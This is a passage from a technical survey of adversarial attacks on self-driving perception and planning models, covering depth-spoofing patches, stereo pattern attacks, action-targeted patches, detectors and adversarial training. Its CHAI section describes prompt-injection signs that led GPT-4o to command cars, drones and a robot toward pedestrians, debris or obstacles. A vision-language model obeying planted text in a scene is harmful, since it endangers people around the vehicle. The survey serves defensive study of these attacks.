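Here D_low is the average estimated distance for the parts of the obstacle that have appeared to move less than average so far, and D_high is the average for the rest. With β above 1, the attack concentrates on the D_low parts, so that the whole obstacle appears to move back together. Other terms make the patch resemble an ordinary road marking and keep the estimated depth of the road surface unchanged.

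Across the eight models, the relative increase averaged 1.507, making the estimated distance about 2.5 times the original. An obstacle 12 metres away would therefore appear to be about 30 metres away. The increase ranged from 0.31 for the most resistant model to 4.49 for the least resistant. The median was about 1.02, which would put the same obstacle at about 24 metres. The models output relative depths rather than metres, so these figures in metres assume that the patch doesn't alter the scale the car uses to interpret the depths.

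The claim that the patch affects any obstacle also holds better for some models than others. A patch that Liu and colleagues computed using only pedestrians still more than doubled Monodepth2's estimated distance to cars. For GLPN, it more than doubled the estimated distance to pedestrians but changed the estimate for cars by only 6% and for roadblocks by about −1%.

More surprisingly, the patches hardly transferred between models. On models other than the one used to compute the patch, the average change was between −7% and 1%, and three methods for improving transfer made little difference. The models evidently depend on the same region of the image but respond to different patterns in it. An attacker can therefore use the saliency analysis to decide where to put a patch, but still needs the target model's parameters to compute the patch's contents.

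The physical test used a printed road, a printed patch and a model car at a scale of about 1:50. The patch roughly doubled Monodepth2's distance estimate in every frame, but the camera's distance to the car varied by the equivalent of only three metres. A real car would approach from much further away and estimate the distance many times before the patch had its full effect. A tracker might flag a sudden jump in an obstacle's distance from 12 metres to 30 as implausible, but none of these tests included a tracker.

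### Distance from two cameras

A stereo system avoids the ambiguity of a single image by comparing the views from two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in clearly different positions in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. This shift, measured in pixels, is the disparity d, and it gives the distance by similar triangles:

Z = fB/d

where B is the distance between the cameras. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) gives 0.3 metres as a common value for driving systems. With f = 1,000 pixels, fB is 300, so a disparity of 15 pixels means that the object is 20 metres away. If the software wrongly matches it at 10 pixels, the object appears to be 30 metres away.

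To find the disparity, the software takes a point in the left image and looks for the most similar point along the same row of the right image. In the notation of Xing and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, it picks the d with the lowest matching cost C(x, d). A pattern that repeats every s pixels causes trouble because

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

for every whole number n. In the example, if stripes on the object repeat every 5 pixels and the true disparity is 15, then 10 and 20 match almost equally well. The software has to choose between distances of 30, 20 and 15 metres with little evidence to separate them.

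The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a finding by a team led by Sara Rampazzi that repeated patterns can make an obstacle appear closer or farther away. The weakness affected several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and learned models. In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking. Ordinary fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

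The team also developed defences that address the ambiguity. For conventional algorithms, the software recognises repeated patterns and avoids selecting the wrong match. The learned models are modified to respond differently to such patterns. The university's announcement does not include error sizes or success rates for the attack or the defences. The team is due to present the full study at the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026.

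Repeating a texture isn't always enough to falsify distance. In one test in *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simply repeated texture was 7 metres away, and the software estimated 7.1 metres. One likely reason is that the patch's edges and the surface around it don't repeat, so the software can match them unambiguously and extend that match across the patch. Adding regular gaps between the repeated textures made the patches much more effective, and Xing and colleagues report that these patches also fooled a commercial Intel RealSense depth camera. The University of Florida team says that a small, carefully placed pattern can be enough, which is compatible with this result if the pattern's structure matters as well as its repetition.

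An attacker can also optimise a whole vehicle's texture to fool stereo matching. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) used a renderer that places the car in both camera images with the correct disparity, so that the texture is optimised on image pairs a real stereo camera could record. The texture makes the car's estimated depth blend into the background, so the car does not appear as a separate object in the depth map. According to the paper, this caused a complete perception system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

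Stereo depth requires images from two lenses, so an attacker may need to alter only one of them. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera, which produced a streak of light in its image. Where the streak appeared, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 metres away, although the true surface was 21 metres away. The clean second lens gave no protection because the system used its image to find matches rather than as an independent check. Lidar could provide such a check, although researchers have designed objects that fool cameras and lidar together.

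## Attacks on models that choose the driving action

A false lane line or a hidden obstacle affects a car only through other software, which uses the perception model's faulty output to decide how to drive. In end-to-end driving, one trained model turns camera images into a planned path, or even into steering and braking commands, so an attacker can target the manoeuvre itself.

### From images to a manoeuvre

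End-to-end models are appealing because engineers can train perception and planning together, as Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) explain in *AD²*. But few of these models control the car alone. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) examined nine open-source agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in the driving simulator CARLA. Some of the agents' models output steering, throttle and brake values directly, but most of the newer ones output waypoints, a list of points for the car to follow. A PID controller then converts the waypoints into commands, using a standard formula that corrects an error according to its size, duration and rate of change.

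Some agents also have hand-written rules that override the model. In TCP and NEAT, the car steers towards the next GPS point on the route if the model's waypoints point too far away from it.

Vision-language driving models process text as well as images and can give reasons for their decisions. In DriveLM, for example, the model answers a chain of questions, such as what is ahead and whether there is a pedestrian, before it answers what the car should do. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD as further examples, and says such models show promise in unexpected situations. A vision-language-action model also produces the car's path or controls itself.

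### A loss defined on the action

To make a car stop, Wong and colleagues used a very simple loss. If the model outputs a braking value b between 0 and 1, the loss is 1 − b. If it outputs waypoints (xᵢ, yᵢ), measured from the car's own position, the loss is

Σᵢ (xᵢ² + yᵢ²)

For four waypoints 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres straight ahead, this is 4 + 16 + 36 + 64 = 120. It reaches 0 only when every waypoint is at the car's current position, which means the plan is to stay there. To make the car steer, they instead minimised

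w₁(v − v*)² + w₂(s − s*)²

where v and s are the model's speed and steering, v* and s* are the values the attacker wants, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The attacker no longer has to work out which false lane line would cause the desired swerve, because backpropagation runs from the planned action to the pixels.

A defender has less to check in an end-to-end model than in a modular system. A modular system can compare a reported lane with a map, but an end-to-end model may not report a lane at all. Sahu and colleagues point out that many methods for detecting attacks need bounding boxes or classification scores, which end-to-end models don't provide. The defender can then check only the input images and the chosen action.

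### When rules overrule the model

Wong and colleagues attacked three agents that use cameras but no lidar: Rails, which outputs controls; NEAT, which outputs waypoints; and TCP, which outputs both. The attacker had the parameters of each agent's vision model but no access to its controller or rules. The team recorded several drives past a chosen spot and pasted a patch into the images at the right size and angle. They then optimised the patch to minimise the action loss plus penalties, such as those that keep the patch printable and smooth. Finally, they put the patch into the simulator and let the unmodified agent drive.

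On a straight road, the patches stopped all three agents. TCP stopped in each of three trials. It didn't stop for a patch of random noise, or for one computed without allowing for changes in colour and lighting.

Steering attacks were much less successful. The patches were meant to send the car into the opposing lane on the straight road and make it miss a right turn elsewhere. They changed the direction of TCP's and NEAT's waypoints, but the steering commands stayed close to normal. TCP's rules had blocked the attack, because the patches pushed the car out of its lane when the team switched those rules off. NEAT still made the turn with its rules off, probably because of its PID controller. However, a constant false direction inserted by hand did get through that controller, so the patch's effect may have been too weak or too brief. Wong and colleagues calculate that TCP's GPS rules alone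 make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

These rules don't prevent attacks that make the car stop, because they compare the car's direction with the route, and a stationary car can be pointing the right way. A rule that overrode braking would be dangerous, since the model might have stopped for a child, who wouldn't appear on the map.

The rules protect less than these results suggest, because none of the attacks was designed to evade them. An attacker who knew the rules could choose a location where they don't apply, or keep the false path just within their tolerance. Wong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which GPS-based rules caused errors in ordinary driving.

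The stopping results also have a weakness, because the team turned off the lighting effects on the patches after simulated daylight bleached them. Printed patches would not keep their colours in the same way. The study also covered only one straight road and one turn, with agents published in 2021 and 2022.

Patches may have little effect on some newer planners. In *Off the Rails* (2026), patches lowered the driving score of the planner GTRS-Dense by at most 3.3%, although digital attacks degraded it substantially. The paper attributes the difference to the difficulty of making one patch work across many scenes, and does not claim that the planner is robust.

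### Altering whole camera frames

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used a digital attack designed to be hard for a person to notice. Flow matching is a way to train an image generator. The generator learns a velocity that carries random noise towards a realistic image along a nearly straight line, so it can produce an image in one step where a diffusion model needs many. The attack uses a trained generator as follows:

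1. Compress a clean camera frame into a smaller set of numbers, then run the generator backwards to find the noise z that would produce it.
2. Add a small change δ_z to the noise and another, δ_u, to the velocity u. Then take one step forwards: z_adv = (z + δ_z) − (u + δ_u).
3. Convert z_adv back into a frame and run it through the target's transformer backbone, the part that extracts features from the image.
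4. Adjust both changes to move those features further from the originals, and repeat for 50 rounds.

The loss gives features in the lower 45% of the image, which usually contains the road, three times the weight of the rest. Wong and colleagues' loss specifies an action, but this one only disrupts the features, so the attacker doesn't control which manoeuvre results.

The attacks targeted SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and TransFuser, which combines cameras with lidar. On single frames, an attack counted as successful if it led to a collision, a departure from the road or a large deviation from the lane. The flow-matching attack succeeded 87.1% of the time on SimLingo in daylight and 69.4% on TransFuser in dense traffic. Projected gradient descent succeeded more often, at 95.5% and 85.0%, but its changes were much easier to see.

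The team also ran SimLingo on ten simulated routes and altered one frame in ten. In the table, similarity measures how close the altered frames are to the originals, and 1 means identical.

| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | Routes where the car got stuck | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% | – |
| Fast gradient sign method | 42.3% | 15.0% | 2.7 | 70% | 0.511 |
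| Projected gradient descent | 23.1% | 16.3% | 2.4 | 70% | 0.555 |
| Natural-looking colour changes | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.912 |
| Flow matching | 17.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 60% | 0.956 |

The colour changes reduced route completion the most, but only by keeping the car from moving, so route completion alone is a misleading measure of how dangerous an attack is. The flow matching attack made the car leave the road most often, while the two cruder attacks caused more collisions.

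Zeng and colleagues call their attack grey-box and say the attacker needs to know only that the target contains a transformer. This is misleading, because the method uses gradients from the target's backbone, and computing them requires the target's parameters. An attacker without those parameters has to compute the frames on another model and rely on them transferring to the target. Frames computed on SimLingo fooled TransFuser only 12.8% of the time, while those computed on TransFuser fooled SimLingo 46.7% of the time. All six attacks scored between 45% and 51% in the second direction, so the flow-matching design made little difference there.

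The attack would also have to be about 20 times faster to do on a road what it did in the simulator. Each altered frame took about 6.7 seconds to compute, while a camera running at 30 frames a second records ten frames in a third of a second. Zeng and colleagues suggest computing perturbations in advance and printing them as patches, but they didn't test this, and printing and distance tend to destroy faint changes.

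It is also unclear why the changes need to be imperceptible, since nobody looks at the frames before the car acts on them. Hiding the changes would matter mainly if software screened the images for signs of an attack.

### Screening the images

AD² is a detector of this kind. Before building it, Sahu and colleagues measured how three camera attacks affect driving. One uses sound to disturb the camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. Another uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured strips. The third digitally adds faint patterns that make object detectors detect objects that aren't there. The team simulated all three on a 1,130-metre route in CARLA and left lidar and the other sensors untouched.

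Each drive's score was the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor started at 1 and fell by half for each pedestrian hit and by 40% for each vehicle hit. TransFuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 when the attack blurred every frame. When the attack blurred one frame in eleven, or about two a second, the score was 36, the same as for completing the route but hitting two vehicles. TransFuser's lidar still worked but evidently didn't compensate for the blurred camera images.

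A second agent, Interfuser, has a safety controller that restricts the actions it can take. It scored 70 with one frame in eleven blurred, but continuous blur reduced its score to 1.5. Under the strongest ghost-object attack, applied to every frame, it scored 50 and TransFuser scored 5.4. But Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74% of the route even without an attack. All these results come from a single route and look noisy. For example, TransFuser scored 100 when strong interference affected one frame in four, but 21.6 when it affected only one in eleven.

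AD² detects attacks by looking for inconsistencies between images. It takes the current and previous frames from the left, centre and right cameras, whose views overlap, and reduces each image to 64 numbers. One small transformer compares the three cameras, and another compares the two moments in time. AD² then labels the input as normal or as one of the three attacks. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, compared with 98.1% for CyberDet, an earlier detector with about 20 times as many parameters. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics processor, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

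AD² achieved its perfect score on the same three attacks used in its training data. Another method, which hadn't learned the attacks and had to recognise them as departures from normal images, separated the blurred images but not the other two kinds. AD² might therefore miss an attack it wasn't trained on. Sahu and colleagues also didn't test it against an adaptive attack, one designed to evade the detector. They argue that such an attack would need very precise sound or radio signals.

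A patch on the road would be harder to detect with this approach because it is part of the scene and so appears consistently across overlapping cameras and successive frames.

### Signs that give orders

An attacker can also write an instruction on a sign for a vision-language model to follow. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", presents a systematic way to design such signs. The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters or gradients, but must be able to query the model and know something about its task and its developers' instructions.

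The attack first searches for wording by having a second language model propose short commands. Software adds each command to several images of the scene and queries the target, and the language model uses the results to propose better commands. This produces about ten candidates.

The second stage searches over wording and appearance together. It tries random combinations of commands and colours, keeps those that work on the most images, and draws later samples mainly from similar combinations. Burbano and colleagues also describe font, size and placement as options, but their main tests varied only wording and colours.

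The driving test put DriveLM's questions to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, using photographs of real streets. With GPT-4o, the attack produced the action the attacker wanted 81.8% of the time, compared with 6.2% without a sign. On images that the search hadn't used, the rate was 81.9%. The attack was less effective on InternVL2.5, which gave the attacker's answer on new images 51.3% of the time with a sign and 33.1% without one.

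In one example, the word "Proceed" failed to move the car towards pedestrians on a crossing, but the same word in different colours succeeded. Burbano and colleagues tested the effects of wording and colour separately on GPT-4o. Commands to proceed succeeded 58.3% of the time with optimised colours and a randomly chosen phrase, 66.2% with optimised wording in plain colours, and 84.2% with both optimised. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so bystanders might not understand them.

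#### Drones and a small robot

In an emergency-landing test, GPT-4o had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for a drone to land on. It never chose the crowded roof without a sign there, but did so in 72.8% of images when a sign was added. In a closed-loop simulation where one roof was covered in debris, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris in 92% of runs after a sign was put up. In another test, text on an ordinary car made a drone's tracking system identify it as a police car in 92% of images.

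The team also tested printed signs on a small robot car whose path was blocked by another robot. GPT-4o commanded the car to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign nearby, compared with 4.3% without a sign. In one explanation, the model identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then concluded from the sign that moving forward was safe. These percentages are based on the model's responses to photographs and don't measure how often the robot crashed.

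#### What this means for cars on sale

Burbano and colleagues didn't test a production car or a model trained specifically for driving. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026), Mobileye said that the attack would matter only to a system that relied entirely on a vision-language-action model, and that its own system combines several models with safety guardrails. An unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no production car was yet controlled by a vision-language model alone. Neither source is independent, but both answers are consistent with the experiment, in which nothing could overrule the model.

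### Patterns and instructions need different defences

A written command works because the model reads it correctly, unlike a patch, which exploits features that a person wouldn't use. A model that reads better may therefore be easier to attack this way. Burbano and colleagues suggest this is why their signs transferred better to new images with GPT-4o than with InternVL2.5.

They also tried an ordinary patch in the landing task, using the parameters of a third model, LLaVA. The patch succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image and 40% of the time when it covered 64%. They argue that step-by-step reasoning makes a model harder to mislead with a patch. That may be true, but one patch method on one model is weak evidence, and they didn't report results for their signs on LLaVA.

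The two weaknesses overlap. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026) measures the distance between the embeddings (lists of numbers) of an image containing text and of the text itself, without using the attacked model's internals. Attacks succeeded more often when this distance was smaller (correlations of −0.71 to −0.93). Small pixel changes can reduce the distance, so an attacker can use them to strengthen a written command.

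Training a model to ignore small pixel changes addresses its sensitivity to patterns, but doesn't teach it which text to obey. It can't ignore all text, because a driver has to follow a handwritten "road closed" sign. Requiring authentication is impractical on a public street, because no one can list in advance everyone who may legitimately direct a car. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found that models differ so much in their vulnerability to text that no single defence suits them all.

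One defence, *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), tests how much a model's answer depends on text in an image. It replaces suspicious words with two different irrelevant phrases and checks whether the model's answers agree. The paper reports a recovery rate of 67.9–75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5–1.1%, but not on driving tasks. This method could cause a car to disregard a genuine diversion sign, because the right decision depends on the sign's words.

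Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to check whether an instruction is appropriate in the situation. Extra sensors alone won't do this, because although radar could confirm that an obstacle is ahead, the robot's model had already reported the obstacle and still chose to proceed. The check has to be able to veto the action. TCP's GPS rules might block a sign's instruction to turn left when the route goes straight, but not one to proceed. To stop the car in that case, it would need emergency braking that works independently of the language model.

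## Training models to resist perturbations

Adversarial training is meant to prevent a model's mistakes, whereas GPS rules and independent brakes act only after the model has made one. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to give the correct answer anyway.

### An attack in every training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with two parts:

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{δ∈S} J(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

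The inner part represents the attacker, who searches a set S of allowed changes, such as all changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, for the perturbation δ that causes the highest loss. The outer part represents the developer, who chooses parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Ordinary training solves only the outer part, with δ fixed at zero.

A typical training step for small images follows these stages, with settings from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*:

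1. Take a batch of 1,024 labelled images and add a random perturbation within 8/255 to each.
2. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent against the model's current parameters, moving each pixel by 2/255 per step.
3. Run the model on the altered images, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the correct labels.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss, then start again with a new batch.

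The developer has to compute new perturbations for every batch because the old ones targeted parameters that have since changed. A model trained on a fixed set of altered images, like the BEVFormer that Lyu and colleagues retrained on one camouflage texture, may learn to resist only those alterations.

In the linear model from earlier, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst perturbation lowers the correct label's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A weight is worth keeping only if it adds more to the score than the attacker can subtract through it. In the example where each input shifts by 1/255, each weight adds 1/255 times its absolute value to the score on average, but an attacker with a limit of 2/255 can subtract twice as much. Adversarial training therefore pushes these weights towards zero, and the model has to rely on other features.

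For a deep network, the attack may miss the worst perturbation, so a low loss during training is evidence of robustness rather than proof.

#### What it costs

With ten attack steps per training step, adversarial training makes eleven forward and backward passes instead of one, but takes only about 7.7 times the compute of ordinary training. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, an ordinary backward pass takes about 2, so an ordinary training step takes 3. An attack step takes 2, because it needs the gradient for the image but not for the parameters, which halves the compute for the backward pass. Ten attack steps and one training step therefore take 23 units. Bartoldson and colleagues' version takes 27, nine times as much as ordinary training, because its loss also compares the model's outputs on the altered and unaltered images.

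Adversarial training requires extra computation only during training. In the car, the resulting network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size. But Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist strong attacks than to label ordinary images, and a larger network is slower both to train and to run in the car.

### From 44% to 74%

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes a random search and improved versions of projected gradient descent. The table compares RobustBench's leading models with an ordinary model and with Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model. ImageNet is a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

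| Images | Limit per pixel | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Adversarial training, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Leading model, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Leading model, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The leading CIFAR-10 model is by Bartoldson and colleagues. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which notes that RobustBench's newest model dates from 2024.

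In 2017, the attack made the model mislabel about half of the CIFAR-10 images it had originally labelled correctly. For the 2024 leader, the share was about a fifth. That is a large improvement, but the leader still fails on changes too small for most people to notice, and CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

Keeping an adversarially trained model secret makes it somewhat harder to attack. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest white-box attacks and 64% under attacks transferred from other models. The 64% figure depends on the surrogate model used to create the attacks, and Awad and colleagues later found that attacks transfer better to robust targets when the surrogate is also adversarially trained.

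### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel made this comparison for 184 models on RobustBench. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the robust models were less accurate than ordinarily trained versions by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the average gap was 8.52 points.

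About half of these comparisons use a related network because nobody had published a result for the exact network with ordinary training. All the ImageNet comparisons use the exact network, but many of the ordinary results come from older training recipes, so the true loss may be larger. Bunzel also compares every robust model with the best ordinary model of any design, which gives an average gap of 17.88 points on ImageNet. That gap is a less useful measure of the effect of adversarial training because it also includes the effect of using a weaker network.

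An average loss of 8.52 points is a large sacrifice for protection against a rare event. The 30 ImageNet models kept an average accuracy of 46.69% under attack. If an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the robust models make fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 15% of all images. Attacks on the road are surely much rarer than that. Adversarial training in a car therefore has to be justified by the harm an attacker can cause by choosing where and when the model fails, rather than by average accuracy.

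#### Why accuracy falls

One explanation is that the loss is unavoidable. Suppose the images in the linear example also contain a bold shape that indicates the correct label 90% of the time and that a change of 2/255 can't disguise. An ordinary model relies on the faint shift, which an attacker can reverse. An adversarially trained model uses the shape and is right 90% of the time, with or without an attack. Without an attack, that is almost ten points less accurate than the ordinary model. In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues gave a theoretical argument of this kind.

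In the same year Hongyang Zhang and colleagues split the errors under attack into two groups: images that the model already gets wrong, and images that it gets right but that lie too close to the boundary with another label. For the CIFAR-10 leader, these groups make up 6.3% and 20.0% of the images. Zhang's training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each:

J(f_θ(x), y) + β · max_{δ∈S} D( f_θ(x), f_θ(x + δ) )

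D measures how much the model's output changes under attack. A larger β makes the output more stable but usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The method lets the developer control this trade-off but doesn't show how much of it is unavoidable.

Other researchers attribute much of the loss to poor training. Leaderboard results partly support this view. Accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images rose between 2017 and 2024, so the first robust models were not at a fundamental limit. But the best models still show a compromise between the two. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, reaches 95.19% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 1.5 points more than the leader, but 69.71% under attack, four points less.

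The perturbation limit itself may cause some of the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a change of 8/255 to a tiny image can make it look like something else even to a person, and their preliminary results suggest that this also happens during training. The model then learns, for example, to call an image a horse when it no longer looks like one.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. The linear example shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable for some data, but not that this is true of road signs. Road signs are designed with bold shapes and colours, so training a model to resist perturbations may reduce its accuracy less on signs than on ordinary photographs.

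### Whether scale would close the gap

More data and larger models account for much of the improvement since 2017. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now add millions made by image generators. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that larger networks such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L have also produced strong results on ImageNet.

To estimate how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial images. They fitted the loss under attack to a formula which, for artificial images of perfect quality, is

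L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

The formula indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with less than a third as many parameters then beat it by almost a percentage point with the same amount of computation. With more computation, the team reached 73.71%.

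But the formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at around 90%. Even approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is about a billion times the computation used for the best model. An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong, but the error would have to be enormous for scaling alone to be a practical solution.

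Part of the remaining gap comes from invalid images. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled all the others correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. Excluding them raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

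The study was small, and the labellers were not independent. The images were only 32 pixels wide, so perturbations within the same limit may do less damage to larger images. Still, the study makes it doubtful that 100% is the right target, and there remains a gap of about 17 points between the model and people on the same attacks.

### Testing a defence against an informed attacker

All these scores depend on the attack used to measure them. If the attack fails for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness, the score is too high.

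Hidden gradients are the most common reason a defence seems robust when it isn't. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels, 17/255 apart, a very small change usually rounds back to the same level. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The attack fails, and the developer wrongly concludes that the model is robust.

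But with a limit of 8/255, an attacker can push about 8 in every 17 pixels over the threshold to the next level, and each of those pixels then changes by 17/255. The average change after rounding is still 8/255, so the attacker can move the linear model's score about as far as without the defence.

To find the perturbation, the attacker rounds the pixels when running the model forwards but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. This works for many steps that have no useful gradient. If a defence instead changes the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random changes, as Athalye and colleagues did over viewpoints.

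Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used such methods in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, all of which claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients.

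Developers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen more published defences, even though the developers had attempted adaptive tests. The team found that no single attack strategy worked against all thirteen.

Some signs of a faulty robustness test can be spotted without designing a new attack. Access to the model's parameters can only help an attacker, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one is probably not working properly. A test is also faulty if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change pixels without limit, since the attacker could replace the whole image.

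#### Re-evaluations on the leaderboard

Four defences listed by RobustBench kept between 0% and 1.35% accuracy under attack in its test, although each labelled about 90% of unaltered images correctly. A fifth, k-Winners-Take-All, scored 18.5% under AutoAttack, but repeated runs of the random search helped reduce this to 7.4%.

RobustBench explains that adaptive tests are slow and can't be standardised, so it uses a fixed set of attacks and restricts the kinds of model it accepts. This makes results easy to compare, but some defences still appear more robust than they are. The table shows four cases in which researchers added a component to an adversarially trained model. The last column gives the lowest accuracy found by any attack, including those aimed at the added component.

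| Added component | Images | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE (2021) | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every case, the component seemed to improve the model under AutoAttack but left it slightly worse than the original under the stronger attack. Transferring perturbations from the original model to the new one helped expose the problem in the neural ODE. Exposing it in MeanSparse required replacing the component with a smoother substitute in the backward pass. RobustBench reports the same pattern on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, so it is unlikely to be specific to one dataset.

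The leading ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse. Its robust accuracy of 62.12% was measured with AutoAttack alone, so the true figure is probably a little lower. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model has fallen only from 46% to 44.04% since 2017.

### Small changes everywhere and large changes in one place

A patch lies outside the set S that these models train against, because its pixels can change by far more than 8/255.

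In the linear model, let W be the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Changing every input by 8/255 can move the score by about 0.031·W. If a patch covers inputs that hold a share r of W, and those inputs start at mid-grey, each can change by 0.5, so the patch can move the score by 0.5·r·W. The patch is therefore the stronger attack when r is above 6.3%. If a tenth of the image holds half of the total weight, a patch there has about eight times the effect of the small changes.

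Training against small changes doesn't stop the weight from concentrating in one region like this. It may even lead a deep network to rely on a few bold features, which a patch can cover or imitate.

#### Training on occluding rectangles

Tong Wu, Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik found in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2020) that adversarial training with projected gradient descent gave classifiers very limited protection against three well-known attacks: eyeglass frames, stop-sign stickers and the adversarial patch.

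They kept the min-max method but changed the attack inside it to a small rectangle that can go anywhere in the image. With the mask notation used earlier for patches, the problem becomes

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{m,p} J(f_θ((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), y) ]

where m gives the rectangle's position and p its contents. The attack first looks for the position where a plain grey rectangle raises the loss most, then uses projected gradient descent to fill that rectangle with the most harmful pattern.

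Searching for a position for the rectangle can take more computation than finding the pattern to put in it. A 7 by 7 pixel rectangle fits into a 32 by 32 image in 676 places, and trying each one takes a forward pass. Wu and colleagues therefore also developed a faster version that uses the gradient to pick a few promising positions and tests only those.

Classifiers trained this way resisted all three physical attacks much better, although eyeglass frames and sign stickers aren't simple rectangles. Training on large changes in a small area apparently mattered more than the exact shape of that area. But the tests covered classifiers rather than detectors, and a developer still has to decide how large a rectangle to train against.

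#### Detectors and lane models

For a detector, the developer must also choose which mistake the training attack should cause: missing a real sign (a hiding attack) or detecting one that isn't there (an appearing attack). Training only against hiding attacks rewards the model for reporting a sign on weak evidence, which could make appearing attacks easier, so the training would need to include both.

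Lane models are harder to train this way because an attack on them can take effect over many images. The dirty road patch needed about 18 camera images to push a car out of its lane, so a training attack that followed the whole manoeuvre would take at least 18 times as much computation as one on a single image. Attacking single images is practical, but it trains the model against errors that may never affect the steering.

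*Securing the Lane* (2025) compared adversarial training with two simpler defences, random noise and blurring, against patch attacks on lane detectors in a driving simulator. Adversarial training and noise significantly reduced the attacks' success without lowering accuracy, but blurring was less effective than hoped.

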